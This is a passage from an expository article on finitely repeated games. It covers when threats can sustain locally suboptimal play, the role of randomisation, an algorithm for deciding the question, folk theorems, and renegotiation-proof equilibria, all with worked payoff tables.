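| Row's action in round 1 | Her payoff against Right | Equilibrium in round 2 | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | (Top, Left), worth 3 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 | (Middle, Right), worth 2 | 4 |
| Bottom | 2 | (Middle, Right), worth 2 | 4 |

The row player gets 4 whatever she does, so she is willing to randomise. The column player always gets 2 in round 2, so in round 1 he plays his best response, Right. The plan is therefore subgame perfect, and play in round 1 is locally suboptimal.

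When a player sacrifices by choosing a single action, the punishment only has to be large enough to deter her from deviating. When she randomises, the later payoffs have to exactly offset the differences in the earlier ones, so that her actions give her the same total. If Top gave her a total of 4.1, she would play it every time, and the column player would switch to Left. If it gave her 3.9, she would never play it.

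Neither player gains from this plan. She gets 4, the least she could get from two rounds of stage equilibria. He expects 1.75 + 2 = 3.75, which is less than the 4 he would get from any two stage equilibria.

### The general theorem

Yang and Rinard prove that when both players can randomise, the last section's three descriptions still identify exactly the games that allow locally suboptimal play, with two changes. V1 and V2 now include payoffs from mixed equilibria, and the pair of actions can be a pair of mixed strategies. As before, if only one player has several equilibrium payoffs, that player must be giving up some payoff at the pair while the other best responds. Every stage game now has an equilibrium, because John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one in mixed strategies.

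Exact matching is unnecessary when both players have several equilibrium payoffs. If some mixed pair is not a stage equilibrium, then some pair of single actions isn't one either, and the players can use that pair in the previous section's construction.

If only the row player has several equilibrium payoffs, the only sacrifice available may be for her to mix between actions that give her different payoffs in the current round. Her later payoffs must then make up that difference exactly. In the two-round plan, the difference was 1, which matched the difference between her equilibrium payoffs. Suppose instead that she got 0.7 at (Top, Right). She would need an extra 1.3 after playing Top, but her pure equilibrium payoffs are 2 and 3, so her totals over the later rounds can differ only by whole numbers.

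The column player can produce the fractional payoff by randomising. When she plays Middle, he gets 2 from either action, so any mixture he chooses is a stage equilibrium. If he plays Left with probability 0.3, her expected payoff is 2.3. In a three-round game, the players can therefore follow Top in the first round with equilibria that give her 3 and 2.3 in the last two rounds, and follow any other action with equilibria that give her 2 in each. Her total is then 6 whether she starts with Top (0.7 + 5.3) or Bottom (2 + 4).

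In Yang and Rinard's general proof, the column player's random choice works as a lottery. This requires an action of the row player's to which he has two best responses. She plays that action while he randomises between the two responses, and she cannot influence the draw. If one comes up, they play her best equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds, and if the other comes up, they play her worst. He is willing to randomise because he gets the same payoff in every stage equilibrium.

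By changing the odds, the players can give her any expected payoff between the two extremes. They use different odds after each action in her original mixture, chosen so that all of those actions give her the same total. They then add some rounds at the end in which she gets her best equilibrium if her original action belonged to the mixture and her worst if it did not. With enough of these rounds, she has no reason to choose an action outside the mixture. (The proof also covers games in which he never has two best responses to a single action. There, his random choice in the first round itself serves as the lottery.)

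### A loss that takes many rounds to repay

The next example has the same structure, but her payoff at (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) is now α, which can be any number below 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | α, 1 |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | α, 1 | 2, 2 |

The column player's payoffs are the same as before, so Right is still his best response when she plays Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4. But playing Top now costs her 2 − α. Yang and Rinard have the players choose equilibria worth 2(T − 1) to her over the remaining rounds if she played Middle or Bottom, and 2(T − 1) + 2 − α if she played Top. Her totals are then equal:

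- Top: α + 2(T − 1) + 2 − α = 2T
- Middle or Bottom: 2 + 2(T − 1) = 2T

Her stage-equilibrium payoffs range from 2 to 3, however low α is, so each later round can compensate her by at most 1. The plan therefore needs at least 2 − α later rounds, or 3 − α rounds in all. At α = −98, that means at least 101 rounds.

The players need about half as many rounds if the column player also randomises in round 1. Suppose the row player tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom, so that the column player expects 1.5 from either of his actions. If he plays Right with probability q, her expected payoff in round 1 is lower than from Middle by q(2 − α) if she plays Top and by (1 − q)(3 − α) if she plays Bottom. When α = −98 and q = 101/201, both differences are about 50.2. She prefers the coin toss to Middle if the players follow Top or Bottom with 51 rounds of her best equilibrium, and Middle with 51 rounds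 of her worst. The game then needs only 52 rounds.

No shorter game is enough. In the shortest game that allows locally suboptimal play, such play must occur in round 1, and the players choose stage equilibria in every later round. The column player therefore best responds in round 1. She must use both Top and Bottom, since otherwise their round 1 strategies would be a stage equilibrium, and each must earn her at least as much in total as Middle. With 50 later rounds, this would require both 100q ≤ 50 and 101(1 − q) ≤ 50, and no q satisfies both.

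| α | Cost of Top against Right | Rounds needed if only she randomises in round 1 | Fewest rounds possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| −8 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| −98 | 100 | 101 | 52 |

Yang and Rinard use a simpler bound that still shows the number of rounds needed grows without limit. The column player must play either Left or Right at least half the time, so one of her two risky actions lowers her payoff by at least (2 − α)/2. A game with fewer than (2 − α)/2 rounds cannot make up that loss.

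### How randomising creates new threats

If a game allows locally suboptimal play when players can't randomise, it still does when they can. The expected payoff from deviating to a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its individual actions, so it can't be higher than the best of them. If no single action is a profitable deviation, no mixture is either, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies remains an equilibrium.

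Randomising can, however, make such play possible where it wasn't before. Sometimes it does so by adding stage equilibria with different payoffs. Yang and Rinard give this example:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Down | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 4, 0 |

There is no pure equilibrium. If the row player plays Up, the column player's best response is D, but against D she would rather play Down. If she plays Down, his best response is A, but against A she would rather play Up.

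If she randomises, playing Up with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, neither A nor D earns him more than 3 on average, so B and C are both best responses. She gets 1 against B and 2 against C whichever action she uses, so she is willing to randomise. The game now has stage equilibria worth 1 and 2 to her, and all of them are worth 3 to him.

He can therefore threaten to play B. In a six-round game, the players can start with (Down, A), which gives him 4 and her nothing, although she could get 4 by playing Up. If she plays Down, he plays C for the other five rounds, and she gets 0 + 10 = 10. If she plays Up, he plays B for those five rounds, and she gets 4 + 5 = 9.

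A new equilibrium can also be worse for both players. In another of Yang and Rinard's examples, each player gets 4 if their actions match and nothing if they don't, but the column player also has a safe action that always gives him 3 and the row player 1. Both players get 4 in every pure equilibrium. If the row player randomises evenly enough between her actions, the safe action becomes a best response for him. In the resulting equilibrium he gets 3 and she gets 1, so it can serve as a punishment for either of them.

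In the game with Top, Middle and Bottom, the player who chooses among those three actions already has two equilibrium payoffs without randomising. But no pair of pure strategies has her accepting less than she could get in that round while the other player best responds. Mixing Top and Bottom makes such a pair possible. Her ability to randomise therefore exposes her to a threat that could not work on her otherwise.

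If both players have several equilibrium payoffs in pure strategies, randomising doesn't affect whether locally suboptimal play can occur. If some pair of actions is not a stage equilibrium, pure strategies are enough for such play to occur. If every pair is a stage equilibrium, every mixture is too, so it can't occur even when players randomise.

### When only one player can randomise

Players may differ in how well they can randomise. In *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) construct games with a single equilibrium in which one player needs far more complex probabilities than the other. This complexity grows exponentially with the number of actions for one player and only linearly for the other.

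Repeating a game can increase the amount of randomness players need. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) find that in repeated two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, even an approximate Nash equilibrium requires each player to have a number of random bits that grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. They also find games with no pure equilibrium whose repeated versions have a Nash equilibrium that needs only a fixed number of random bits. These results concern Nash equilibrium, not subgame perfection.

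Yang and Rinard analyse the extreme case, in which the row player can use any mixture and the column player can use only single actions. The three descriptions still apply, with V1 and V2 taken from the stage equilibria that remain available. But if only the row player has several equilibrium payoffs and her sacrifice is a mixture, each payoff gap between the actions in that mixture must also equal a sum of differences between her equilibrium payoffs.

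The next game fails this condition:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

When the column player can't randomise, the row player's equilibrium payoffs are 2 and 3. Any suitable mixture must include both Top and Bottom. Top earns her 0.5 less than Bottom against Right, and Bottom earns her 0.5 less than Top against Left. Her total payoffs from later rounds can only differ by whole numbers, so they can't offset the 0.5 gap. She therefore can't be indifferent between Top and Bottom, which makes locally suboptimal play impossible in a game of any length.

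She can't create the missing half by randomising her own actions, because if one led to a better total than another, she would always choose it. Therefore, as Yang and Rinard prove, her total must be a sum of her equilibrium payoffs when the players choose a stage equilibrium in every round.

If the column player can randomise too, two rounds are enough. In round 1, the row player plays Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4, while the column player plays Right. If she played Top, then in round 2 she plays Middle and he chooses Left or Right with equal probability, which gives her 2.5 on average. Otherwise they play (Middle, Right). Her expected total is 4 whether she starts with Top (1.5 + 2.5) or Bottom (2 + 2).

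The players can meet the condition more easily by combining differences of opposite signs across rounds. Suppose her equilibrium payoffs are 0, 2 and 5, so no two of them differ by 1. Over two rounds, equilibria worth 5 and 0 give her a total of 5, while two equilibria worth 2 give her 4, which is enough to make up a gap of 1.

The effect of letting the row player randomise also depends on which player has several equilibrium payoffs. Suppose only the column player does, and locally suboptimal play is impossible in pure strategies. It then stays impossible when she alone can randomise. In such a game, whenever she best responds to one of his actions, that action is also a best response to hers. His action is therefore a best response to any mixture of her best responses to it, so randomising doesn't help her threaten him.

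### Deciding the question by computer

If a game doesn't allow locally suboptimal play, searching for it by solving the game for two rounds, then three, and so on would never end. Even in the example with α = −98, which does allow it, the search would find only stage equilibria until it reached 52 rounds.

Yang and Rinard's theorem leads to an algorithm that always finishes, because it examines only the stage game:

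1. Find all the stage equilibria, including mixed ones. There may be infinitely many, but a finite list of extreme equilibria is enough to describe them.
2. Compare each player's payoffs across the list. If each player has only one, the answer is no.
3. Otherwise, look for a suitable pair of strategies.

If both players have several equilibrium payoffs, step 3 only requires checking whether either player's action ever affects that player's own payoff. If so, some pair of actions is not a stage equilibrium, and the answer is yes.

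If only the row player has several, the computer checks every pair consisting of a column player's action and a row player's action that is not a best response to it. For each pair, it finds the highest probability she can put on her action while his remains a best response to her mixture. This is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. If the highest probability is above zero for any pair, the answer is yes.

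In the game with Top, Middle and Bottom, Right is a best response for him as long as she plays Bottom at least as often as Top. She can therefore play Top with a probability of up to 1/2 while Right remains a best response for him.

Step 3 is fast. If each player has ten actions, it requires solving at most 100 linear programs. Each can be solved in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Yang and Rinard note that trying every combination of actions the players might mix could take exponential time.

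Step 1 is the bottleneck because finding all the equilibria of a two-player game is NP-hard. No algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even deciding whether a game has only one equilibrium is NP-hard. A method that could answer the question without listing all the equilibria might avoid this limit.

### More than two players

For games with any number of players, Yang and Rinard prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, but the necessary condition is slightly weaker than the sufficient one.

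Locally suboptimal play can occur only if the stage game has a combination of strategies at which every player with only one equilibrium payoff is best responding and at least one other player is not. As with two players, this is because in the last round with locally suboptimal play, a player with a single equilibrium payoff has nothing to lose later by best responding.

The sufficient condition adds a requirement that the players can make up any gaps exactly. They can do so if they have a lottery, which here means two stage equilibria such that every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium, and in which some player with a single equilibrium payoff behaves differently. That player's random choice then does the job that the column player's did above. Without a lottery, the condition can still hold if each player who is not best responding meets one of these requirements:

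- The player's sacrifice is a single action, so there is no gap to match.
- The player's equilibrium payoffs include every number in some interval.
- Sums of differences between the player's equilibrium payoffs can make up the gaps, on average over the random choices of the players with a single equilibrium payoff.

In many games, the two conditions give the same answer. For example, if every player has several equilibrium payoffs, any combination of actions that is not a stage equilibrium is enough, and nobody has to randomise to make a sacrifice.

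The uncertain cases are games where some player can make a suitable sacrifice only by randomising, and the players have no evident way to make up the payoff gaps. Yang and Rinard show that a way always exists when there are two players and both can randomise, but they could not tell whether the properties their proof uses hold for larger groups. They therefore left open the exact condition for more than two players, and whether any algorithm can decide the question.

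In the MIT doctoral thesis *Player Capability and Locally Sub-Optimal Behavior in Strategic Games*, Yang (2023) likewise claims a complete characterisation only for two players. I know of no later work that closes the gap.

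## How much can threats sustain in a long game?

Players who can enforce one sacrifice can often enforce many, so their average payoffs in a long game may be far from those of any stage equilibrium. Theorems about which average payoffs players can sustain are called folk theorems, because game theorists knew the original one, for infinitely repeated games, before anyone published it.

### Two limits

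The game that introduced cooperation by threat shows which averages are possible at all:

| | Cooperate (C) | Defect (D) | Punish (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Defect (D) | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Punish (P) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

On a graph, the feasible combinations of payoffs fill the four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 5). They include (1, 4.75), which the players can average by choosing (C, C) in a quarter of the rounds and (C, D) in the rest.

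A combination is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. With pure strategies the minmax payoff here is 1, because a player who faces P can play P too. An opponent who mixes D and P can lower it to 0.75. No equilibrium gives a player an average below their minmax payoff, since the player could do better by best responding in every round.

In 1985, Benoît and Krishna proved that long games often have no other limits. Their theorem has two conditions, which Gossner (1995) restates in *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies*:

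- Each player has at least two different stage-equilibrium payoffs.
- The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, for example, it must be a solid and not a flat sheet.

Under these conditions, for any margin of error, however small, every sufficiently long game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come within that margin of each feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs. The same minimum length works for all the combinations. The theorem assumes that players either use pure strategies or can see the probabilities with which the others choose their actions.

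With two players, the dimension condition is unnecessary if some feasible pair of payoffs gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. The game above meets this requirement, and threats in it can be very one-sided. Suppose the players repeat a five-round cycle of (C, D) three times and then (C, C) twice. After 20 cycles they play (D, D) once, and if anyone deviates they play (P, P) to the end.

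The row player gets 8 from each cycle and the column player gets 23. The row player is most tempted to defect in the first round of a cycle, when D would earn her 3 instead of 0. But she would then get 1 in each of the other four rounds, for a total of 7 instead of 8. The column player gives up 1 in each (C, C) round, but if he refused, he would lose at least 2 later. Over 101 rounds, she gets 163 and he gets 463. If both had defected throughout, each would have got 303.

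### Punishing at a loss

Punishing is easy in that example because (P, P) is a stage equilibrium. In many games, the action that holds a player to the minmax payoff also hurts whoever uses it. Nobody would choose that action in a single round, so the players need a reason to punish.

Consider three players whose minmax payoffs are all 0. Nobody can get more than 5 or less than −1 in a round. One stage equilibrium pays everyone 5, another pays everyone 3, and none pays anyone less than 3. Suppose the players want to sustain an average of about 2 each. The theorem covers this target, even though every stage equilibrium pays each player more. Switching to a stage equilibrium would reward a deviator, so the players need the minmax punishment.

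The following plan adapts the one in Benoît and Krishna's later proof:

1. **Target path.** The players choose outcomes that pay everyone 2, until the closing run begins.
2. **Punishment.** If someone deviates, the other two hold that player to 0 for five rounds, at a cost that may take their own payoffs down to −1.
3. **Reward.** From then until the closing run, the players choose outcomes that pay the deviator 1 and each punisher 2.
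4. **Closing run.** In the last 42 rounds, they play the stage equilibrium that pays 5.

Anyone who deviates during a punishment or reward phase becomes the next player to be punished. If someone deviates in the last 14 rounds before the closing run, there isn't enough time for both phases. The players then go straight to a stage equilibrium, and in the closing run they play the one that pays 3.

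Let n be the number of rounds left before the closing run, including the current one. A player who deviates early gets at most 5 now, then 0 for five rounds, then 1 in each of the other n − 6 rounds, for a total of at most n − 1.

| Player | Total from complying | Most from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the target path | 2n | n − 1 |
| The earlier deviator, in the reward phase | n | n − 1 |
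| A punisher, at the start of a punishment | −5 + 2(n − 5) = 2n − 15 | n − 1 |

The player being punished is already playing a best response, and deviating can only prolong the punishment. The punisher will carry out the punishment if at least 14 rounds remain, which is why the plan treats the last 14 rounds separately. With 50 rounds left, for example, punishing yields 85 and refusing yields at most 49. The punisher accepts five bad rounds because they lead to 2 per round afterwards, whereas a player who refuses to punish is punished in turn and then gets only 1 per round.

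The plan would not work if everyone returned to the target path after a punishment. A punisher would still get 2n − 15 by complying, but could now get 5 + 2(n − 6) = 2n − 7 by refusing and then receiving 0 for five rounds. To deter that, the others would have to punish a punisher who refused for nine rounds. Deterring anyone from refusing to carry out those nine rounds would take a punishment of 15 rounds, and deterring the next refusal would take 24. Fudenberg and Maskin describe this difficulty in infinitely repeated games with discounting, where punishments cannot keep getting more severe, and solve it for three or more players by rewarding the punishers.

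The dimension condition makes such rewards possible. After a punishment, the players must be able to give the deviator a lower payoff than the others, whichever player deviated. They can't do this if two players' payoffs always rise and fall together.

### Why the closing run can stay short

The closing run only has to deter deviations in the 14 rounds before it. A deviator can gain at most 6 per round, the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, or 84 over those 14 rounds. A late deviation lowers the deviator's payoff in the closing run from 5 to 3 per round, so 42 rounds are enough to cancel that gain.

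None of these numbers depends on the length of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds, each player averages (958 × 2 + 42 × 5)/1,000 = 2.126. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the average is about 2.013.

The closing run is needed only to protect the 14 rounds before it. Those 14 rounds leave enough time for a punishment and a reward, which protect the rounds before them. The same reasoning applies all the way back to round 1, so the plan does not unravel.

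This also explains the condition on equilibrium payoffs, since each player must have something to lose in the closing run. If the players prefer different stage equilibria, they can alternate between them, as in the two-player construction.

The final threat can start out very small. If a short game has equilibria that differ slightly in value to every player, the players can repeat it until the difference is as large as they need. In some games, a small prize at the end can take the place of multiple equilibria. Benoît and Krishna consider firms that choose how much to produce and have only one equilibrium, which therefore recurs in every round of any finite game. If the firms have a penny to divide at the end, and can lose their share by misbehaving, they can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs, given enough patience and enough rounds. Because the firms can adjust quantities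 by tiny amounts, they can start with an agreement only slightly better than the equilibrium, which the penny is enough to enforce. The threat of losing that agreement over many rounds can then support a more ambitious one.

As the players' discount factors approach 1, a long finite game that meets the theorem's conditions can sustain the same average payoffs as an infinitely repeated one. For a fixed discount factor below 1, the payoffs the two games can sustain may differ, however long the finite game is.

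### Reaching players who have only one equilibrium payoff

When a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of the stage game, the others may still be able to punish that player if they are themselves under threat, as in the game with Help. Smith used this idea to replace the requirement that every player have distinct equilibrium payoffs.

In Smith's example, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and player 3 chooses between two tables, here called Mild and Harsh. Payoffs are listed in order of player number.

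If player 3 chooses Mild:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Middle | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Down | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | −1, −1, 0 |

If player 3 chooses Harsh:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Middle | −1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Down | −1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |

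Mild always gives player 3 a higher payoff than Harsh, so player 3 chooses Mild in every stage equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 then get 2 each. Only player 3's payoff varies, from 2 at (Middle, Left, Mild) to 3 at (Up, Left, Mild).

The other players can make player 3 choose Harsh by giving player 3 a payoff of 3 in each later round after compliance and 2 after refusal. If players 1 and 2 choose Up and Left, choosing Harsh lowers player 3's payoff by 4, from 3 to −1. Four later rounds make up for this loss.

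When player 3 chooses Harsh, Up is always best for player 1 and Left is always best for player 2, so player 2 gets 1 instead of the usual 2. In a five-round game, the players can start with (Up, Left, Harsh) and then play (Up, Left, Mild) four times. This gives player 2 a total of 9, compared with 10 from repeating any stage equilibrium five times. With fewer than five rounds, player 3's possible later losses are too small to make choosing Harsh worthwhile, so player 2 always gets 2 per round.

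**Player 1.** Now that player 2 also has something to lose, the others can make player 2 choose Centre while player 3 chooses Harsh. Player 1 can then get at most 0, by playing Up.

A ten-round plan puts the three steps together. The players start with (Up, Centre, Harsh), which pays 0, −1 and −1. What they do next depends on who deviated:

| Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Rounds 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
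| Players 2 and 3 both complied | Up, Left, Mild | Up, Left, Mild |
| Only player 2 deviated | Up, Left, Harsh | Up, Left, Mild |
| Only player 3 deviated | Middle, Left, Mild | Middle, Left, Mild |

If both deviate, they can play any stage equilibrium. Player 2 gets −1 + 18 = 17 by complying. Switching to Left in round 1 gives player 2 a payoff of 1 in that round, 1 in each of the two Harsh rounds, and a total of 14 over the last seven, which also adds up to 17. Player 3 gets −1 + 27 = 26 by complying and 2 + 18 = 20 by switching to Mild.

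Punishing player 2 requires a separate check because player 3 has to choose Harsh twice. If player 3 complies, they get −2 + 21 = 19 over the last nine rounds. If player 3 refuses in round 2, the players switch to (Middle, Left, Mild) for the rest of the game, and player 3's total is also 19 (3 + 16). Refusing in round 3 is worse than complying, so player 3 never gains by refusing and the threat against player 2 is credible.

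Player 1 gets 18 under this plan, compared with 20 from playing a stage equilibrium in each of ten rounds. Smith's figure for player 1 was at least 19 rounds, but ten are enough with the payoffs above.

Once everyone has something to lose, the players can build a closing run and use the same phases as before, so in a long enough game player 1's average can be close to the minmax payoff of 0. For example, the players could spend slightly more than a third of the rounds at (Up, Left, Mild) and the rest at (Middle, Left, Harsh). Their averages would be just above 0, 2/3 and 1/3, although players 1 and 2 each get 2 in every stage equilibrium.

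Smith calls his contribution conceptual because games that need such a chain are rare. In almost all games, in a precise mathematical sense, if one player has several equilibrium payoffs, then every player does. The example depends on many payoffs being exactly equal.

### Players whom no threat can reach

If the chain never reaches a player, that player gets the same payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with a given finite number of rounds, with or without discounting. That payoff is the player's single stage-equilibrium payoff, multiplied by the number of rounds if nobody discounts.

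Smith's proof works backwards, like the proof for games in which nobody has more than one equilibrium payoff. The unreached players have nothing to lose later, so they best respond in the current round. Whatever the other players do, the unreached players are therefore at a Nash equilibrium of a smaller game among themselves. If the others' actions could change an unreached player's payoff in that smaller game, the chain would have reached that player. So each unreached player gets the usual payoff in this round too.

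Smith compares the result to the zero-one laws of probability theory, which show that certain events must have probability 0 or 1. Either the chain reaches every player and a folk theorem holds, or at least one player's payoff is permanently fixed. In the second case, making the game longer doesn't let a modest threat change that player's average payoff even slightly.

### When two players always get the same payoff

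The dimension condition fails if two players' payoffs always move together. Yang and Rinard discuss an example from Benoît and Krishna's 1985 paper in which players 2 and 3 get the same payoff in every cell. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 the column, and player 3 East or West.

If player 3 chooses East:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

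If player 3 chooses West:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Every player has more than one equilibrium payoff, since (A, Left, East) gives everyone 3 and (A, Right, West) gives everyone 2. This makes locally suboptimal play easy to arrange. In a four-round game, the players can start with (A, Left, West), which gives each of them 1, and then play the better equilibrium three times. If anyone deviates in the first round, all the players play the worse equilibrium three times instead. Player 3 has the most to gain from deviating in that round, but gets 1 + 9 = 10 in total by complying and only 3 + 6 = 9 by deviating.

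Each player's minmax payoff is 0. Yet players 2 and 3 average at least 0.5 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game is.

To hold player 2 to 0, player 1 must choose B and player 3 must choose East, but player 3 could then get 1 by switching to West. To hold player 3 to 0, player 1 must choose C and player 2 must choose Right, but player 2 could then get 1 by switching to Left. The others can't reward player 3 for punishing player 2, because player 2 would receive the same reward.

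The proof considers the chance, p, that players 1 and 2 choose C and Right in the first round:

- If p is at most 1/2, player 3 can choose West. West pays player 3 at least 1 in every cell except (C, Right), so the expected payoff is at least 1/2.
- If p is more than 1/2, player 1 chooses C more than half the time. Player 2 can then choose Left, which pays 1 against C whatever player 3 does, so the expected payoff is again at least 1/2.

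One of the two players can therefore secure at least 0.5 in the current round, followed by at least the worst equilibrium payoff of the remaining game. Since both players always earn the same payoff, this lower bound applies to both. By induction, each gets at least 0.5T over T rounds.

A combination such as 0.2 each is therefore feasible and individually rational, but no equilibrium comes close to it. So a game can have locally suboptimal play even if the players cannot reach every such combination. Conversely, in the game where every cell is a stage equilibrium, the players can reach every such combination, but locally suboptimal play is impossible.

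The economist Quan Wen proposed replacing the minmax payoff in games like this one with the effective minmax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player when anyone who shares that player's interests may also respond. For players 2 and 3 it is 0.5. Player 1 can toss a coin between B and C while player 2 chooses Right and player 3 chooses East, and then neither player 2 nor player 3 can get more than 0.5 by switching. If the effective minmax payoff replaces the ordinary one, Benoît and Krishna's later theorem needs no dimension condition.

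Shared interests also caused the error in Smith's proof. Demeze-Jouatsa gives a game in which players 1 and 2 always earn the same and the target payoff is 1.5 each. During a punishment, Smith's strategies ignore deviations by the punished player or by anyone with equivalent payoffs. Player 1 can therefore provoke a four-round punishment, earn 2 in each of those rounds by best responding, and deviate again as soon as it ends. Even if each deviation earns nothing, player 1 averages 8/5, or 1.6, per round, which is more than the target. Demeze-Jouatsa's proof prevents this with a final phase in which payoffs depend on a record of the players' earlier behaviour.

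### Punishing with hidden probabilities

The harshest punishment often requires randomising. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always chooses heads is easy to exploit. But the other players see only the punisher's actions, not the probabilities used to choose them, and the punisher may prefer one action to another.

As in the last section, later payoffs can make up the difference. Benoît and Krishna arrange this with a lottery that everyone can observe. Gossner does without the lottery, under the same two conditions as the 1985 theorem. After a long punishment, the players apply a statistical test to each punisher's actions. Those who pass are rewarded near the end of the game with equilibria they prefer.

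Gossner's test checks how often a punisher chose each action against each combination of the other players' actions. If the punisher is supposed to choose heads half the time, heads should appear in about half of the rounds in which the others chose any given combination. Checking only the overall frequency would not be enough, because a punisher who alternated between heads and tails would use each half the time, but the opponent could predict every move. If the opponent had noticed the pattern, heads would appear in every round with some combinations and in no round with the others.

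Gossner proves that a punisher who randomises as required will pass the test with high probability, whatever the other players do. Gossner also proves that if all the punishers pass, the punished player's average payoff during the punishment can't be much above the minmax payoff. The reward can be large enough to make deliberately failing unprofitable, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the game. Gossner doesn't specify what the punishers do in each round, because it is enough that they want to pass.

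### Games outside the folk theorem

When the theorem's conditions fail, players cannot reach some payoffs that look possible, such as (4, 4) in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2020) determines which average payoffs players can approach in any finitely repeated game when they use pure strategies or can see the probabilities with which the others choose their actions.

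This required changing both of the original limits, so Demeze-Jouatsa (2019), in *Essays on finitely repeated games*, uses recursive versions of feasibility and the effective minmax payoff. The ordinary versions allow too many payoffs. Players whom no threat can influence will always best respond, so the others can't rely on any outcome that requires them to do something else, either as a target or as a punishment.

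All these results assume that every player sees what the others did. Hörner and Renault (2023), in *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring*, study games in which players see only an imperfect public signal of each other's actions, as when firms see the market price but not their rivals' output. Their folk theorem for these games requires slightly stronger conditions than Benoît and Krishna's, plus conditions from earlier work on infinitely repeated games with imperfect signals. They give three counterexamples to show that these conditions are tight.

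## Would players carry out a punishment that hurts them both?

In the three-action game, a player who defects too early sets off a run of (P, P), which gives each player 1 per round. Each would get 3 per round from (D, D), so the punishment hurts the player who was cheated as much as it hurts the cheat. If they can talk, either could propose forgetting the defection and playing (D, D). Both would gain, and because (D, D) is a stage equilibrium, neither would have a reason to break the new agreement.

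A player who expects to be forgiven will defect, because in a two-round game she then gets 5 + 3 = 8, compared with 4 + 3 = 7 from cooperating. The threat is subgame perfect because neither player can gain by abandoning (P, P) alone, but both can gain by abandoning it together. LSE's *Variations on Repeated Games* calls the first property individual credibility and asks whether such punishments also have collective credibility.

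Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, are sceptical of any equilibrium in which the punishments hurt both players. Economists often assume that players will settle on a good equilibrium because they can negotiate before the game. Farrell and Maskin think it is inconsistent to assume this without also allowing the players to negotiate their way out of a bad equilibrium later.

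### Working back from the last round

Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, study equilibria that survive this objection. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, sets out a definition for two players that works backwards:

1. With one round left, list the payoff pairs of all the stage equilibria. Cross out any pair if another pair on the list gives both players more.
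2. With two rounds left, list every pair of totals that the players can support when all their rewards and punishments come from the pairs that survived step 1. Again, cross out any pair if another on the list gives both players more.
3. Repeat this for three rounds, four rounds and so on, always using only the survivors from the step before.

An equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if, after every history, the players' payoffs for the rest of the game are among the survivors. The players may still punish each other, but only with continuations that they would not both want to replace.

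In the three-action game, this leaves very little:

| Rounds left | Totals the players can support | Survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 each, 1 each or 0.75 each | 3 each |
| 2 | 6 each, 4 each or 3.75 each | 6 each |
| 3 | 9 each, 7 each or 6.75 each | 9 each |

Only (D, D) survives in the last round, so threats fail in every earlier round too. The players choose (D, D) throughout, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating once would give each player 7, but that payoff is not on the two-round list because it depends on the threat of (P, P). Over ten rounds each player gets 30, compared with 39 under the plan backed by (P, P).

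Being able to talk therefore lowers each player's payoff by 9. Ray suggests that the better plan might make sense if the players could talk only once, before the game.

### Threats that survive

A punishment is safe from renegotiation if someone would lose by calling it off. In the original two-round game, where the row player accepts 2 instead of 3, the column player gets 1 in every cell, so he neither gains nor loses by forgiving her. The threat survives under Ray's definition, which requires both players to gain from a change of plan. It would fail if the definition required only that one player gain and the other not lose.

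In the changed version of that game, the column player gets 4 if he punishes the row player and only 1 if he forgives her. With pure strategies, the threat meets both standards.

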